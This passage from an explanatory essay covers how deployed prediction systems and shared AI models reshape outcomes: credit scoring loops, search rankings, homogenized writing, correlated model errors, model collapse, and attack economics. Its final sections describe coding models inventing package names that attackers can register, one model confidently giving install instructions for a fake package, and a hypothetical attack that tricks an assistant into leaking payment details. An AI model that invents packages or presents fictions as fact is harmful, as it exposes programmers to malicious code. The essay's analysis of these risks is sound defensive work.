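| Retrained twice | 0.248 | 74.8% | 75.0% | 0.1877 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

Retraining converges to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where predictions match outcomes. The model with the lowest average error is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333. It overstates group A's risk by almost seven percentage points, but its average error is lower because it pushes the two groups further apart. Outcomes are easier to predict in a group where more than three-quarters of people do the same thing than in one closer to an even split. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call changing the population in this way steering, and they call fitting the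 population as it is learning.

Steering here causes more people in group A to fall behind on payments, so "optimal" refers to the lender's prediction error, not to anyone's welfare. Under the same framework, a lender that wanted fewer missed payments could choose a loss function that counts them.

A lender can't find the better model by testing on past records. On data collected under the stable model, the better model, with θ = 0.333, has an error of 0.194, higher than the stable model's 0.1875. Its advantage appears only after the lender starts using it and borrowers' behaviour shifts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a lender collects there give it no reason to change its model.

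### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the population reacts to the model, and β and γ together determine how strongly the model reacts to the data.

- ε is the sensitivity of the population. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the populations they create are at most ε × d apart. The distance between populations is the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one population into the other.
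- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, the least it curves upwards as the parameters move away from the best ones. When γ is large, new data shift the best model only a little.
- β is the smoothness of the loss, the most that its slope can change for a given change in the data or the parameters. When β is large, a small shift in the data can pull the model a long way.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance by a factor of more than 1,000. In the two-group example the factor is 0.2, and the distance falls from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. A small ε also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one, provided the loss does not change too fast with the data.

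If ε is too large, retraining can overshoot. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) uses travel times as an example. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes on a dry day and would take 42 on a wet one, but each minute the forecast goes above 30 keeps enough drivers away to shorten the trip by half a minute. If an app predicts 42 minutes, the trip takes 36. After retraining, the app predicts 36 and the trip takes 39. It then predicts 39 and the trip takes 37.5, and the predictions eventually settle at 38.

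If each extra minute in the forecast instead shortens the trip by 1.5 minutes, retraining moves the app's forecast from 42 minutes to 24, then to 51, then to 10.5, in ever larger swings. As Grunberg and Modigliani's proof implies, there is a forecast that would come true if the app published it, in this case 34.8 minutes, but retraining moves the app away from it.

Retraining can also fail when people react more weakly. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is convex but not strongly convex (γ = 0), the model can jump between two extremes forever, however small ε is. The 2020 paper on travel times found the same threshold, γ/β, for models that developers adjust in small steps. In its experiments, updating the live model after every new case worked better than waiting to collect more data when people reacted weakly, but worse when they reacted strongly.

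### Simulated loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated lender. They took the records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, chosen so that about 45% had defaulted, and trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to predict default from ten features. Applicants could change three of these: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real estate loans they had. Each applicant shifted each of the three in the direction that lowered the predicted risk, by ε times the model's weight on that feature. The changes did not affect whether the person defaulted.

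When ε was small, retraining settled within a few rounds. When it was large, the model never settled, and in a version with only two features, the parameters visibly jumped back and forth. For adjustment in small steps, none of the ε values the researchers tried met the condition they had proved sufficient for convergence at the time, but the model still converged when ε was small. Retraining can therefore succeed even when the condition isn't met.

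In the simulation every change is an attempt to game the score, but real applicants don't always change for that reason. Someone who pays off a loan gets a better score and also becomes a safer borrower. A lender that treats every improvement as gaming would discourage the people it most wants to lend to. Podimata describes research that separates features that cause the outcome from those that only accompany it, so that a lender can reward people for changing the features that cause it.

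### What a 1% pilot would show

Whether a small trial reveals any of this depends on why people react. The figures in the table are illustrative, not published results. They use the lender with two groups and assume it first tries its score on 1% of borrowers.

| How borrowers react | ε in the 1% pilot | Group A's rate in the pilot (predicted: 70%) | Group A's rate when everyone has a score | Group A borrowers needed to notice the error in the pilot |
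|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each borrower reacts to their own score | 0.2 | 74% | 74% | About 1,000 |
| The reaction grows with the share of people scored | 0.002 | 70.04% | 74% | About 10 million |

The last column gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, if the lender knows for certain that the rate without a score is 70%.

Higher interest belongs in the first row because larger payments make a borrower more likely to fall behind, regardless of what the lender charges other people. The pilot therefore shows the whole effect.

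Gaming is probably closer to the second row. Hardly anyone works out how to raise a score that affects 1% of borrowers, but once every application depends on it, websites explain it and firms sell advice on raising it. If gaming does follow the second row, ε in the pilot is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. A lender that retrained on the pilot data would move θ from 0.2 to 0.2004 and conclude that its first model was almost perfect.

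A real score would cause both reactions, but the pilot would detect only one. Much of the theory about predictions that change outcomes also assumes that a person's outcome depends only on their own score. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this fails in a school with limited resources, where extra help for one pupil can mean less for another. The French job seekers experienced the same displacement.

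### Moving a search result down one place

Search engines rank pages partly by predicting what people want, and the ranking affects what they click. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the case depended partly on how much traffic a change in ranking can redirect. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this effect without the search engines' cooperation, using a browser extension they wrote that randomly rearranged search results before the user saw them, for example by swapping the first two. Over five months, 85 volunteers made about 46,000 usable clicks, nearly all on Google.

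Google's first result got 43% of clicks in its usual position and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. It lost more than half its clicks when moved down two places. For searches that also showed advertisements and shopping boxes, the first result got 66% fewer clicks when it was one place lower and below those elements than when it was first without them. *Performative Power* (2022), which defined the measure behind the experiment, applied that measure to an older study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised its clicks by about 21%.

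In every arrangement, the result shown first got the most clicks, so every ranking was close to performatively stable. A search engine that judged its ranking only by clicks would find support for whichever order it had chosen. Google's order wasn't arbitrary, though, because its usual top result drew more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension put them there.

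The volunteers were people the researchers knew or contacted by email, so the percentages may not hold for everyone. The researchers also had to assume that rearranging one page didn't affect a person's later searches.

Eighty-five people were enough to show how users react, because each user reacts to their own screen. The experiment could not show how website owners react, because they have no reason to rewrite their pages to suit a ranking rule until the search engine applies it to everyone.

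### Pupils at risk of dropping out

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a dropout risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9, based on more than 40 features. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department did not tell schools how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what the schools did.

The accuracy of a dropout warning system is hard to interpret because schools may act on its predictions. If a pupil with a high risk score drops out, the model may have been right and the school may have done nothing, or the school may have tried to help and failed. If the pupil graduates, the model may have been wrong or the help may have worked. If the school used the warnings to prevent every predicted dropout, the model would look inaccurate because none of those pupils would drop out.

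Even when every pupil gets a score, a cutoff allows a comparison. Pupils just above and just below it are nearly alike, so a jump in graduation rates there suggests that the label changed what happened to them. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a study of Wisconsin schools that found such a jump in favour of pupils whom the model rated less likely to graduate. The study's own conclusion was more cautious, and its results could not reliably rule out that the scores had no effect. The comparison also covers only pupils near the cutoff, so it provides little evidence about those at greatest risk.

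### Patients whose treatment depends on a prediction

In medicine, a prediction can come true because doctors act on it. In a hypothetical case, a model gives a group of intensive-care patients a 10% chance of survival, doctors withdraw treatment, and 10% survive. The prediction matches the outcome exactly, even if 30% would have survived with treatment. Doctors have long worried about such cases after severe brain injuries, where a poor prognosis can lead to a decision to end life support.

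Predictions can also fail because people act on them to prevent the predicted outcome. The 2020 paper on travel times gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and then looks exaggerated.

A randomised trial can detect both problems if it compares patients whose doctors see the prediction with patients whose doctors don't, and counts deaths instead of correct predictions. The trial doesn't need to be full-scale, because one patient's treatment usually has little effect on another's. A hospital that checks only whether predictions match outcomes repeats OpenAI's mistake of judging its update by thumbs-up clicks.

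Treatment cutoffs cause a further problem when the hospital retrains its model. Suppose certain patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack, a drug halves that risk, and doctors prescribe the drug whenever the predicted risk is above 20%. The first model predicts 30%, the patients get the drug, and 15% have heart attacks. The hospital retrains the model on these patients, so it now predicts 15%. Doctors stop prescribing the drug, and the risk returns to 30%.

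No single prediction for these patients is stable, because any prediction above 20% is too high and any at or below 20% is too low. Grunberg and Modigliani's proof doesn't apply, because the outcome jumps at the cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

### Online learning and mixtures of models

Farina and Perdomo point out that earlier proofs of convergence excluded such cutoffs, although schools and hospitals routinely use them. They also cite a 2026 result that finding a single stable model is computationally intractable in general once εβ/γ exceeds 1, even without sudden jumps.

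Farina and Perdomo let the institution choose at random among several models, which come from an online learning algorithm that updates the model as each case arrives. The algorithm's regret after T cases is the total loss of the models it used, minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same cases. An algorithm is called no-regret if this gap, divided by T, shrinks towards zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that the mixture of all the models such an algorithm has used, each with equal probability, approaches stability, meaning that no fixed model would do noticeably better on the data that the mixture creates. The proof needs no assumption about how people react.

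In the heart patient example, the hospital predicts the average heart attack rate among all patients so far, instead of retraining on only the latest ones. This is a no-regret method here. Patients get the drug whenever the prediction is above 20%, which lowers the average, and go without it whenever the prediction is below 20%, which raises the average. The prediction settles close to 20%, two-thirds of the patients get the drug, and 20% have heart attacks, as predicted.

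The runaway loop has stopped, but a third of the patients don't get a drug that would have helped them. Predicting just above 20% for every patient would get the drug to everyone and cut the heart attack rate to 15%. It would also lower the average squared error from 0.16 to 0.13.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that, however people react to predictions, there is an efficient way to find predictions that match outcomes on average, both overall and within chosen groups. But these predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Morgenstern asked whether a social forecast can be correct. The proof shows that it can, but being correct in this sense is too weak a standard for choosing a model.

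### Testing whether the model causes the change

A lender whose predictions get worse may not know if its own score is responsible, because interest rates, unemployment and new competitors change borrowers too. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test called CheckerBoard, which temporarily replaces the model. It divides the range of a feature, such as income, into bands and gives everyone in a band the same prediction. After a fixed number of cases, it swaps the predictions between bands. If a type of applicant becomes more common whenever their band gets the favourable prediction, the predictions are probably causing the change, because the effects of a recession would not follow the timing of the swaps.

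The researchers knew of no real dataset with a confirmed effect of this kind, so they tested the method mainly on simulated streams of 100,000 cases and on three datasets to which they had added artificial reactions. The method detected the effect more reliably when they waited longer between swaps. When there was no effect, it raised an alarm in up to 20% of runs, depending on the settings, although they had set the statistical test's error rate at 1%.

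Detection got worse when the checkerboard handled only some of the cases and an ordinary model handled the rest, because the feedback it caused was weaker. A lender that tested only a small share of applicants could therefore miss the effect for the same reason a pilot would. Testing all applicants would mean granting and refusing loans by a pattern unrelated to risk, which would be expensive. A hospital could not justify making decisions about patients that way.

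### Nobody has measured the distribution map

The theory depends on D(θ), but Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded it from real deployments. A lender learns D(θ) only for the models it has actually used. Testing other models on real applicants just to see how they react would be expensive and could be unethical. Researchers have mostly made up the reactions, either for artificial data or, as in the credit simulation, for real records.

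The simulated applicants also knew exactly how the model weighed each feature. The survey quotes a 2022 paper's objection that people won't react this way "unless the population being modelled consists mostly of data scientists". Real applicants see a decision, or at most a score, and have to guess how the model works. Podimata finds growing interest in modelling applicants who only partly understand the rule, but no agreed way to do it. In one alternative the survey describes, rejected applicants copy some features of other people chosen at random.

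Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a lender sees a whole population after each deployment, not just its model's overall performance, so it can calculate how any other model would have performed on that population. If it also has an upper limit on ε, which measures how strongly the population responds to changes in the model, it can work out how far off those calculations could be and rule out some models without trying them. But a lender that has only run a 1% pilot might set that limit a hundred times too low.

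*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that every model in use changes its surroundings, and that institutions should keep responding to those changes instead of looking for a stable point. One of its examples is a formula for pricing options that "made itself true" because traders used it. The case of the heart patients supports part of this argument, since a stable model can serve people badly. But to respond, an institution has to know how people react to its model, and it can't learn that by checking the model's accuracy.

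Time may be the largest practical obstacle. The theory assumes that people finish reacting before the lender retrains, and that the same model always produces the same population. Drivers adjust to a new route within hours, but a lender may wait years to find out who defaulted. If that wait is two years, the two rounds of retraining that brought θ from 0.2 to 0.248 take four years. By then, borrowers will have changed for reasons unrelated to the score.

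## Shared AI models: similar ideas, shared errors and training on model output

When many people take ideas from the same AI model, their work may become more alike even as each piece improves. Early evidence comes from an online experiment with 293 writers in Britain, reported in Doshi and Hauser (2024), *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*.

Each writer wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults on a topic such as an adventure on the open seas. One randomly chosen group wrote unaided. Writers in the second group could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and those in the third could ask for up to five such ideas. Nearly nine in ten writers with access asked for at least one. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had used AI. The table gives the differences from the unaided group.

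| Access to AI | Novelty rating | Usefulness rating | Similarity to the group's other stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea | +5.4% | +3.7% | +0.87 points |
| Up to five ideas | +8.1% | +9.0% | +0.72 points |

"Usefulness" includes whether a publisher might develop the story into a book. Similarity is scored from 0 to 100 using embeddings, which represent each text's meaning as a list of numbers, so texts with similar content have similar numbers. Scores for stories written without AI spanned about 8 points, so access to AI moved the average by roughly a tenth of that range.

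The effect is modest and was measured on very short stories. The writers couldn't change the prompt, and nobody paid them to stand out. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer has a reason to use AI, but the range of stories narrows if everyone does.

### Why ratings don't show a loss of variety

A rating describes one story, so it doesn't measure how much stories differ from one another. Suppose unaided writers are equally likely to choose any of 100 plots, while AI users are equally likely to choose any of the ten that the model suggests most often. Suppose also that AI users' stories get ratings 8% higher.

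| Share using AI (s) | Average rating (unaided = 100) | Pairs of stories with the same plot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100.08 | 1.0009% |
| 0.1 | 100.8 | 1.09% |
| 0.5 | 104 | 3.25% |
| 1 | 108 | 10% |

The last column is 1% + 9% × s², because the extra matches occur only when both writers used AI. Ratings rise in a straight line, so each stage of a rollout looks as good as the one before, but most of the repetition appears in the later stages.

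A small trial can still find the loss if it compares AI users' stories with one another. A hundred such stories make 4,950 pairs, of which about 495 would share a plot, compared with about 50 among 100 unaided stories. This is why Doshi and Hauser could detect the effect with about 100 writers per group. As with ChatGPT's flattery, changing the measurement matters more than adding people. But the calculation assumes that the number of AI users doesn't affect how they write.

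### How much people add to the model's ideas

Without human involvement, models produce much less varied text than people do. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a study by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which each human essay added two to eight times as much to the variety of a collection as a GPT-4 essay did. Studies differ on how much of this sameness remains after people work on the text.

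Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, collected 50 answers for each way of working on each of eight tasks, four about stories and four that asked for a scientific hypothesis. They then mixed aided and unaided answers to simulate different shares of people using AI. As adoption rose, quality generally rose and variety generally fell, most steeply when users copied the model's answer. Variety fell less when people edited the model's draft or the model polished theirs. When the model supplied only ideas and people wrote the answers, variety at full adoption was slightly lower than without AI for stories but higher for hypotheses.

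*Who Thinks First?* (2026), an experiment with essays, found no loss of variety among its human participants. Their essays were about equally spread out in meaning in all four groups, from 0.179 to 0.188, and the unaided group appears from the figures to have had the lowest spread. Essays written by the model alone were 64% less spread out than those by unaided people.

Doshi and Hauser's writers also had little reason to write differently from one another. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two trials in which people wrote short stories or product pitches, with or without a chatbot. Some could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality. Among chatbot users, those with the originality bonus wrote more varied pitches. Their stories were also more varied, but that trial was smaller and the difference could be due to chance.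 Even with the originality bonus, chatbot users' work was less varied than that of people writing alone.

People with more experience of AI relied more on its suggestions and wrote more similar texts, so variety could fall further as users gain experience. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which people's work stayed more alike after they lost access to AI. A one-afternoon trial would miss both effects.

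Developers can reduce this similarity. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by having ten AI personas write the story ideas. It concludes that the trade-off between quality and variety may come from giving everyone the same setup. Nguyen and colleagues also found more variety in most settings when they used five models and many personas instead of one model.

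### Ten employers, one screening model

When a shared model makes decisions instead of suggesting ideas, its users can all make the same mistake. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a region that plants a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. It differs from herding in financial markets because the users don't need to watch or copy one another.

Suppose ten firms each reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all ten reject the same good applicant with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion cases. If they all use the same model and it judges each applicant the same way every time, all ten reject the same good applicant in one case out of ten. Each firm's error rate is 10% in both situations, so an auditor who examines only one firm can't distinguish them.

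This example assumes that firms reject everyone below a fixed standard. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if firms keep hiring until they have filled a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people end up without work whether or not the firms share a model, though sharing one changes who those people are. This reply is good for hiring but weaker for lending, where a lender can often approve everyone who meets its standard.

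Monoculture can also hurt the employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared ranking that is more accurate. The second firm hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

For example, let three candidates be worth 100, 50 and 0. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60% of the time. (The errors follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates in the wrong order. Each such pair multiplies the likelihood by 0.5 in the private rankings and 0.46 in the shared one.) A firm's hire is then worth, on average:

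| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 63.8 | 61.8 |

The shared ranking is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms adopt it and get 61.8, less than the 62.1 they had before. The loss arises because the second firm to choose must take the second name on the shared list, whereas with separate lists that disagree it would get its own first choice, based on a fresh opinion. A firm that tested the shared ranking alone would find a gain of nearly 2 points, while the full-scale effect is a loss of 0.3.

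Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, a more accurate shared ranking can have this effect no matter how accurate the private rankings are. But the loss in the example is small, and it disappears once the shared ranking puts the best candidate first more than about 61% of the time.

Later theory has mostly made the danger look smaller. Hedden and Raghavan report a proof that when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best achievable. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a similar bound and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to welfare in hiring markets like the one it models. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that results can improve drastically if firms consider how rivals will use the same recommendations.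 In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, a single model that averaged many independent assessments did better than separate models, though building one may be impractical.

They find another objection more compelling. A hiring platform may stop showing a good candidate after the first few recruiters scroll past, and then, as with a performatively stable credit score, collect no data that would correct the mistake.

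### Do different models make different mistakes?

Buying from different suppliers helps firms avoid monoculture only if the suppliers' models make different errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guessing, and 42% across 349 models on another, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models from different companies.

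Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer attracts people as well as models. To account for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, then measured agreement beyond what those estimates predicted. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, using a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

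Pairs of models with the most similar writing scored 0.167, and the most dissimilar pairs scored 0.086. Similarity was measured by how much better a compression program could shrink two models' texts together than separately, after an adjustment for the characters they used. Choosing models that write differently should therefore reduce shared errors, but even the most dissimilar pairs still shared some.

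A common safeguard is to ask several models and take the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right on more than 99% of questions.

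Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a different model, about 20% had none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, so the figure isn't a count of mistakes. In another version, where each firm filled one job, firms that all shared a single model made the worst hires of any AI setup, but the applicants they hired got jobs they liked better.

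The correlation also affects safety checks in which one model grades another. In the same study, models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. The model that checks answers in OpenAI's replay of old conversations could similarly miss errors it would make itself.

### Training on model output

Text from a popular model also ends up in the training data of later models. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises the best-known experiments on this, by Shumailov and colleagues (2024). They found that training models indiscriminately on text from other models makes the rare parts of the original data disappear. Researchers call this model collapse.

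Chance alone can make a rare subject disappear when models train on model output. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 is about that subject, and each new model learns only from 1,000 sentences that the previous one wrote. There is about a 37% chance that the first batch contains no sentence on the subject, in which case the next model can't learn it. After ten rounds, the chance that the subject has vanished is about 84%, even if every model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data.

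Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse is avoidable if developers add generated data to the original data instead of replacing it. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) calls the two procedures "Accumulate" and "Replace". For example, a model might estimate the average of its data in each round and generate a new batch of the same size around that estimate, adding a chance error. Under Replace, the next model sees only the new batch, so the errors add up and their variance after t rounds is t times that of one round. Under Accumulate, the batch from round t is only 1/t of the data, so its error is weighted by 1/t. The variance after t rounds is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t² times that of one round, and this sum never exceeds 1.65.

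| Rounds of training | Typical error, Replace | Typical error, Accumulate | Original data's share under Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 | 1% |

The original data limit the error even when they are a tiny share of the total. The 2026 paper studies a similar setting where the developer can't tell real data from generated data, and finds that collapse is avoidable even when the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

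Researchers still disagree about whether accumulating data across rounds of training prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which the error levels off even when each model trains on only a sample of the accumulated data, but it also cites a paper arguing that accumulation merely delays collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of generated data can cause collapse. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), simulated diffusion models, the kind used to generate images, drifted steadily away from the real data when only a tenth of each round's data was fresh. Some of the disagreement seems to be about definitions, since an error that levels off above its starting point can count either as collapse or as avoiding it.

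### How much of the web AI has written

The effect of training on model output depends in practice partly on how much generated text developers collect. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from a public archive of the web and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. They estimate that 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

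Estimates for new pages are higher. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found signs of AI in 35% of English-language pages in the July 2026 archive that were dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, so this group may not be typical. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the research firm Graphite estimates that AI has written about half of new articles since early 2025, and that share has grown little.

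Old pages mostly stay online next to new ones, so the web is closer to Accumulate than to Replace. AI text is least common on sites that other important sites link to. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6% of pages in the best-connected group and 27.5% in the least connected. Developers can favour the best-connected sites and reuse archives from before 2022. But those archives contain nothing about later events, and a small business or local club may appear only on the kind of page where AI text is spreading fastest.

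A study quoted in FlowingData's *estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026) found evidence that more AI text makes the web's content less varied in meaning and more positive in tone, but no statistically significant evidence that factual accuracy or variety of style had fallen.

### What a developer could check before release

A developer can measure how similar a model's outputs are without any users. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, compared 50 model outputs per task with what people had written for the same task. For smartphone slogans, two outputs from GPT-5.4 differed on average only 18% as much as slogans from two people. All three models tested were less varied than people on stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. When GPT-5.4 was given a mixture of personalities, its slogans reached 93% of the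 human variety.

They also estimate how much value users would lose from this. The estimated loss is γ(1 − e^(−XΔ)), where γ is the value of being distinctive, X is the number of other people using the model and Δ is the model's excess similarity. With ten other users, the estimated loss is 73% to 96% of γ. That is probably too high, because the formula uses a gap in average similarity as the chance that any one other user's work makes yours redundant.

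Testing the model alone can also exaggerate the loss of variety. In *Who Thinks First?*, such a test would have predicted much more similar essays, but the essays people wrote with AI were as varied as those they wrote without it. Nguyen and colleagues got better forecasts by adding an estimate of how strongly the model influences its users, taken from trials of other models with the same way of working. This roughly halved the error of a forecast based on the adoption share alone, from 0.031 to 0.016.

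Developers can also compare models' errors before release, since leaderboards already record the answers, and they can run repeated training in a laboratory. None of these tests can show how people will react once a model is widely used. Readers may tire of the same plots and reward writers who avoid them, as Jo and Raghavan's bonus did, or writers may rely on the model more as they get used to it. The results of repeated training also depend on what people publish and which old pages survive.

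An employer testing a tool for screening job applicants can't see how many of its rivals use the same model, but the supplier has a list of its customers.

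## Attackers who wait until a system is widely used

Criminals and propagandists deliberately look for errors in AI systems, and they put more work into systems that have more users. A system with a serious weakness can therefore get through a small trial without being attacked.

### What an attack has to earn

An attack for money pays when

N × q × v > F

where N is the number of users, q is the chance that any one of them falls victim, v is the attacker's gain per victim and F is the fixed cost of preparing the attack. Suppose someone could trick an AI assistant into revealing its users' payment details. One user in 10,000 would fall victim, each victim would be worth $100, and the attack would cost $50,000 to prepare. Each user is then worth one cent to the attacker on average, so the attack pays only above five million users.

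| Users (N) | Expected takings | Profit after preparation costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (a pilot) | $100 | −$49,900 |
| 1 million | $10,000 | −$40,000 |
| 5 million | $50,000 | $0 |
| 100 million | $1 million | $950,000 |
| 1 billion | $10 million | $9.95 million |

The assistant has the same weakness in every row. The pilot's users are safe only because attacking them would lose money. Even someone who had already prepared the attack would do better to wait, because using it during the pilot would earn about $100 and might prompt the developer to fix the weakness.

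Security economists often reason this way. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that criminals keep up an attack only if they expect to gain more than it costs them, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. He separates scalable attacks, such as spam, whose cost hardly grows with the number of targets, from attacks that take work on each target. If each attempt costs c, the condition becomes N × (q × v − c) > F. In the example, q × v is one cent, so an attack that costs two cents per attempt loses money however many users there are.

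Florêncio and Herley had used this argument in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth.

Herley also thinks that people overestimate v, the amount an attacker earns per victim. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, and criminals could apparently sell access to infected computers for only $100 to $180 per thousand. At 15 cents per victim, the attack in the example would need 3.3 billion users to be profitable.

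### Macs and search engines

For years, Macs had very little malware. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when that would change. He assumed that an infected computer is worth the same to a criminal whatever its make, that no Mac has antivirus software, and that every other computer has software that stops 80% of new malware. Macs then become the better target when their share of all computers, m, is greater than 0.2 × (1 − m), which means a share above one-sixth.

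Attackers came earlier than that. In April 2012 a program called Flashback infected about 700,000 Macs, when Macs made up about 11% of computers, according to USENIX, an association for computing professionals. O'Donnell explained in an article carried by MacSurfer that antivirus software had improved more than he had assumed. By the article's calculation, a detection rate of 93% lowers the threshold to 6.5%.

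But Macs had passed 6.5% years before, so the corrected model predicts the attack too early instead of too late. O'Donnell acknowledged that he had left out the cost of learning to write malware for a different system, which belongs in F. His model predicted the direction of change better than its timing. In 2015, when Macs had nearly 17% of the desktop market, a security firm found 948 samples of Mac malware, compared with 180 in the previous five years (reported in MacDailyNews 2015).

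Flashback also supports Herley's doubts about v. According to MacRumors' *Security Firm Symantec Analyzes the Profitability of the OSX.Flashback Botnet* (2012), its makers installed their advertising fraud on about 10,000 of the infected Macs and generated $14,000 in three weeks, or $1.40 per machine. They apparently never collected the money, because they couldn't complete the steps advertising companies require before paying.

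Web search had a similar problem with people seeking customers. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, by Brin and Page, describes the 1998 prototype of Google, which covered at least 24 million pages. The prototype ranked a page partly by the links from other pages, treating each link as a kind of recommendation. Hardly anyone used it, so nobody had much reason to create links to manipulate its rankings.

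*Ranking Billions of Web Pages Using Diodes* describes how specialists developed ways to inflate search rankings once millions of dollars depended on appearing on the first page of results. Creating misleading links takes time and money, which is worth spending only if a high ranking brings in customers. As with the gaming of credit scores, a test of the prototype could not have revealed this manipulation.

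### Package names that coding models invent

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for the programming language Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish on them, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload.

Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In a small test this is a nuisance, because the programmer gets an error and looks for something else. But if an attacker has registered the invented name and published malicious code under it, installing the package infects the programmer's computer.

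*PackMonitor* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 19.7% of the packages that models recommended did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated that study with five newer models and 199,840 answers to programming questions. The newer models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. Most of the improvement came from open models catching up, since commercial models had averaged 5.2% in the earlier study. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of several companies' models.

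Models can also write convincingly about packages that don't exist. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), 16 of 17 models treated an invented package as real when asked for help with it. One model gave installation instructions, a usage example and a security tip.

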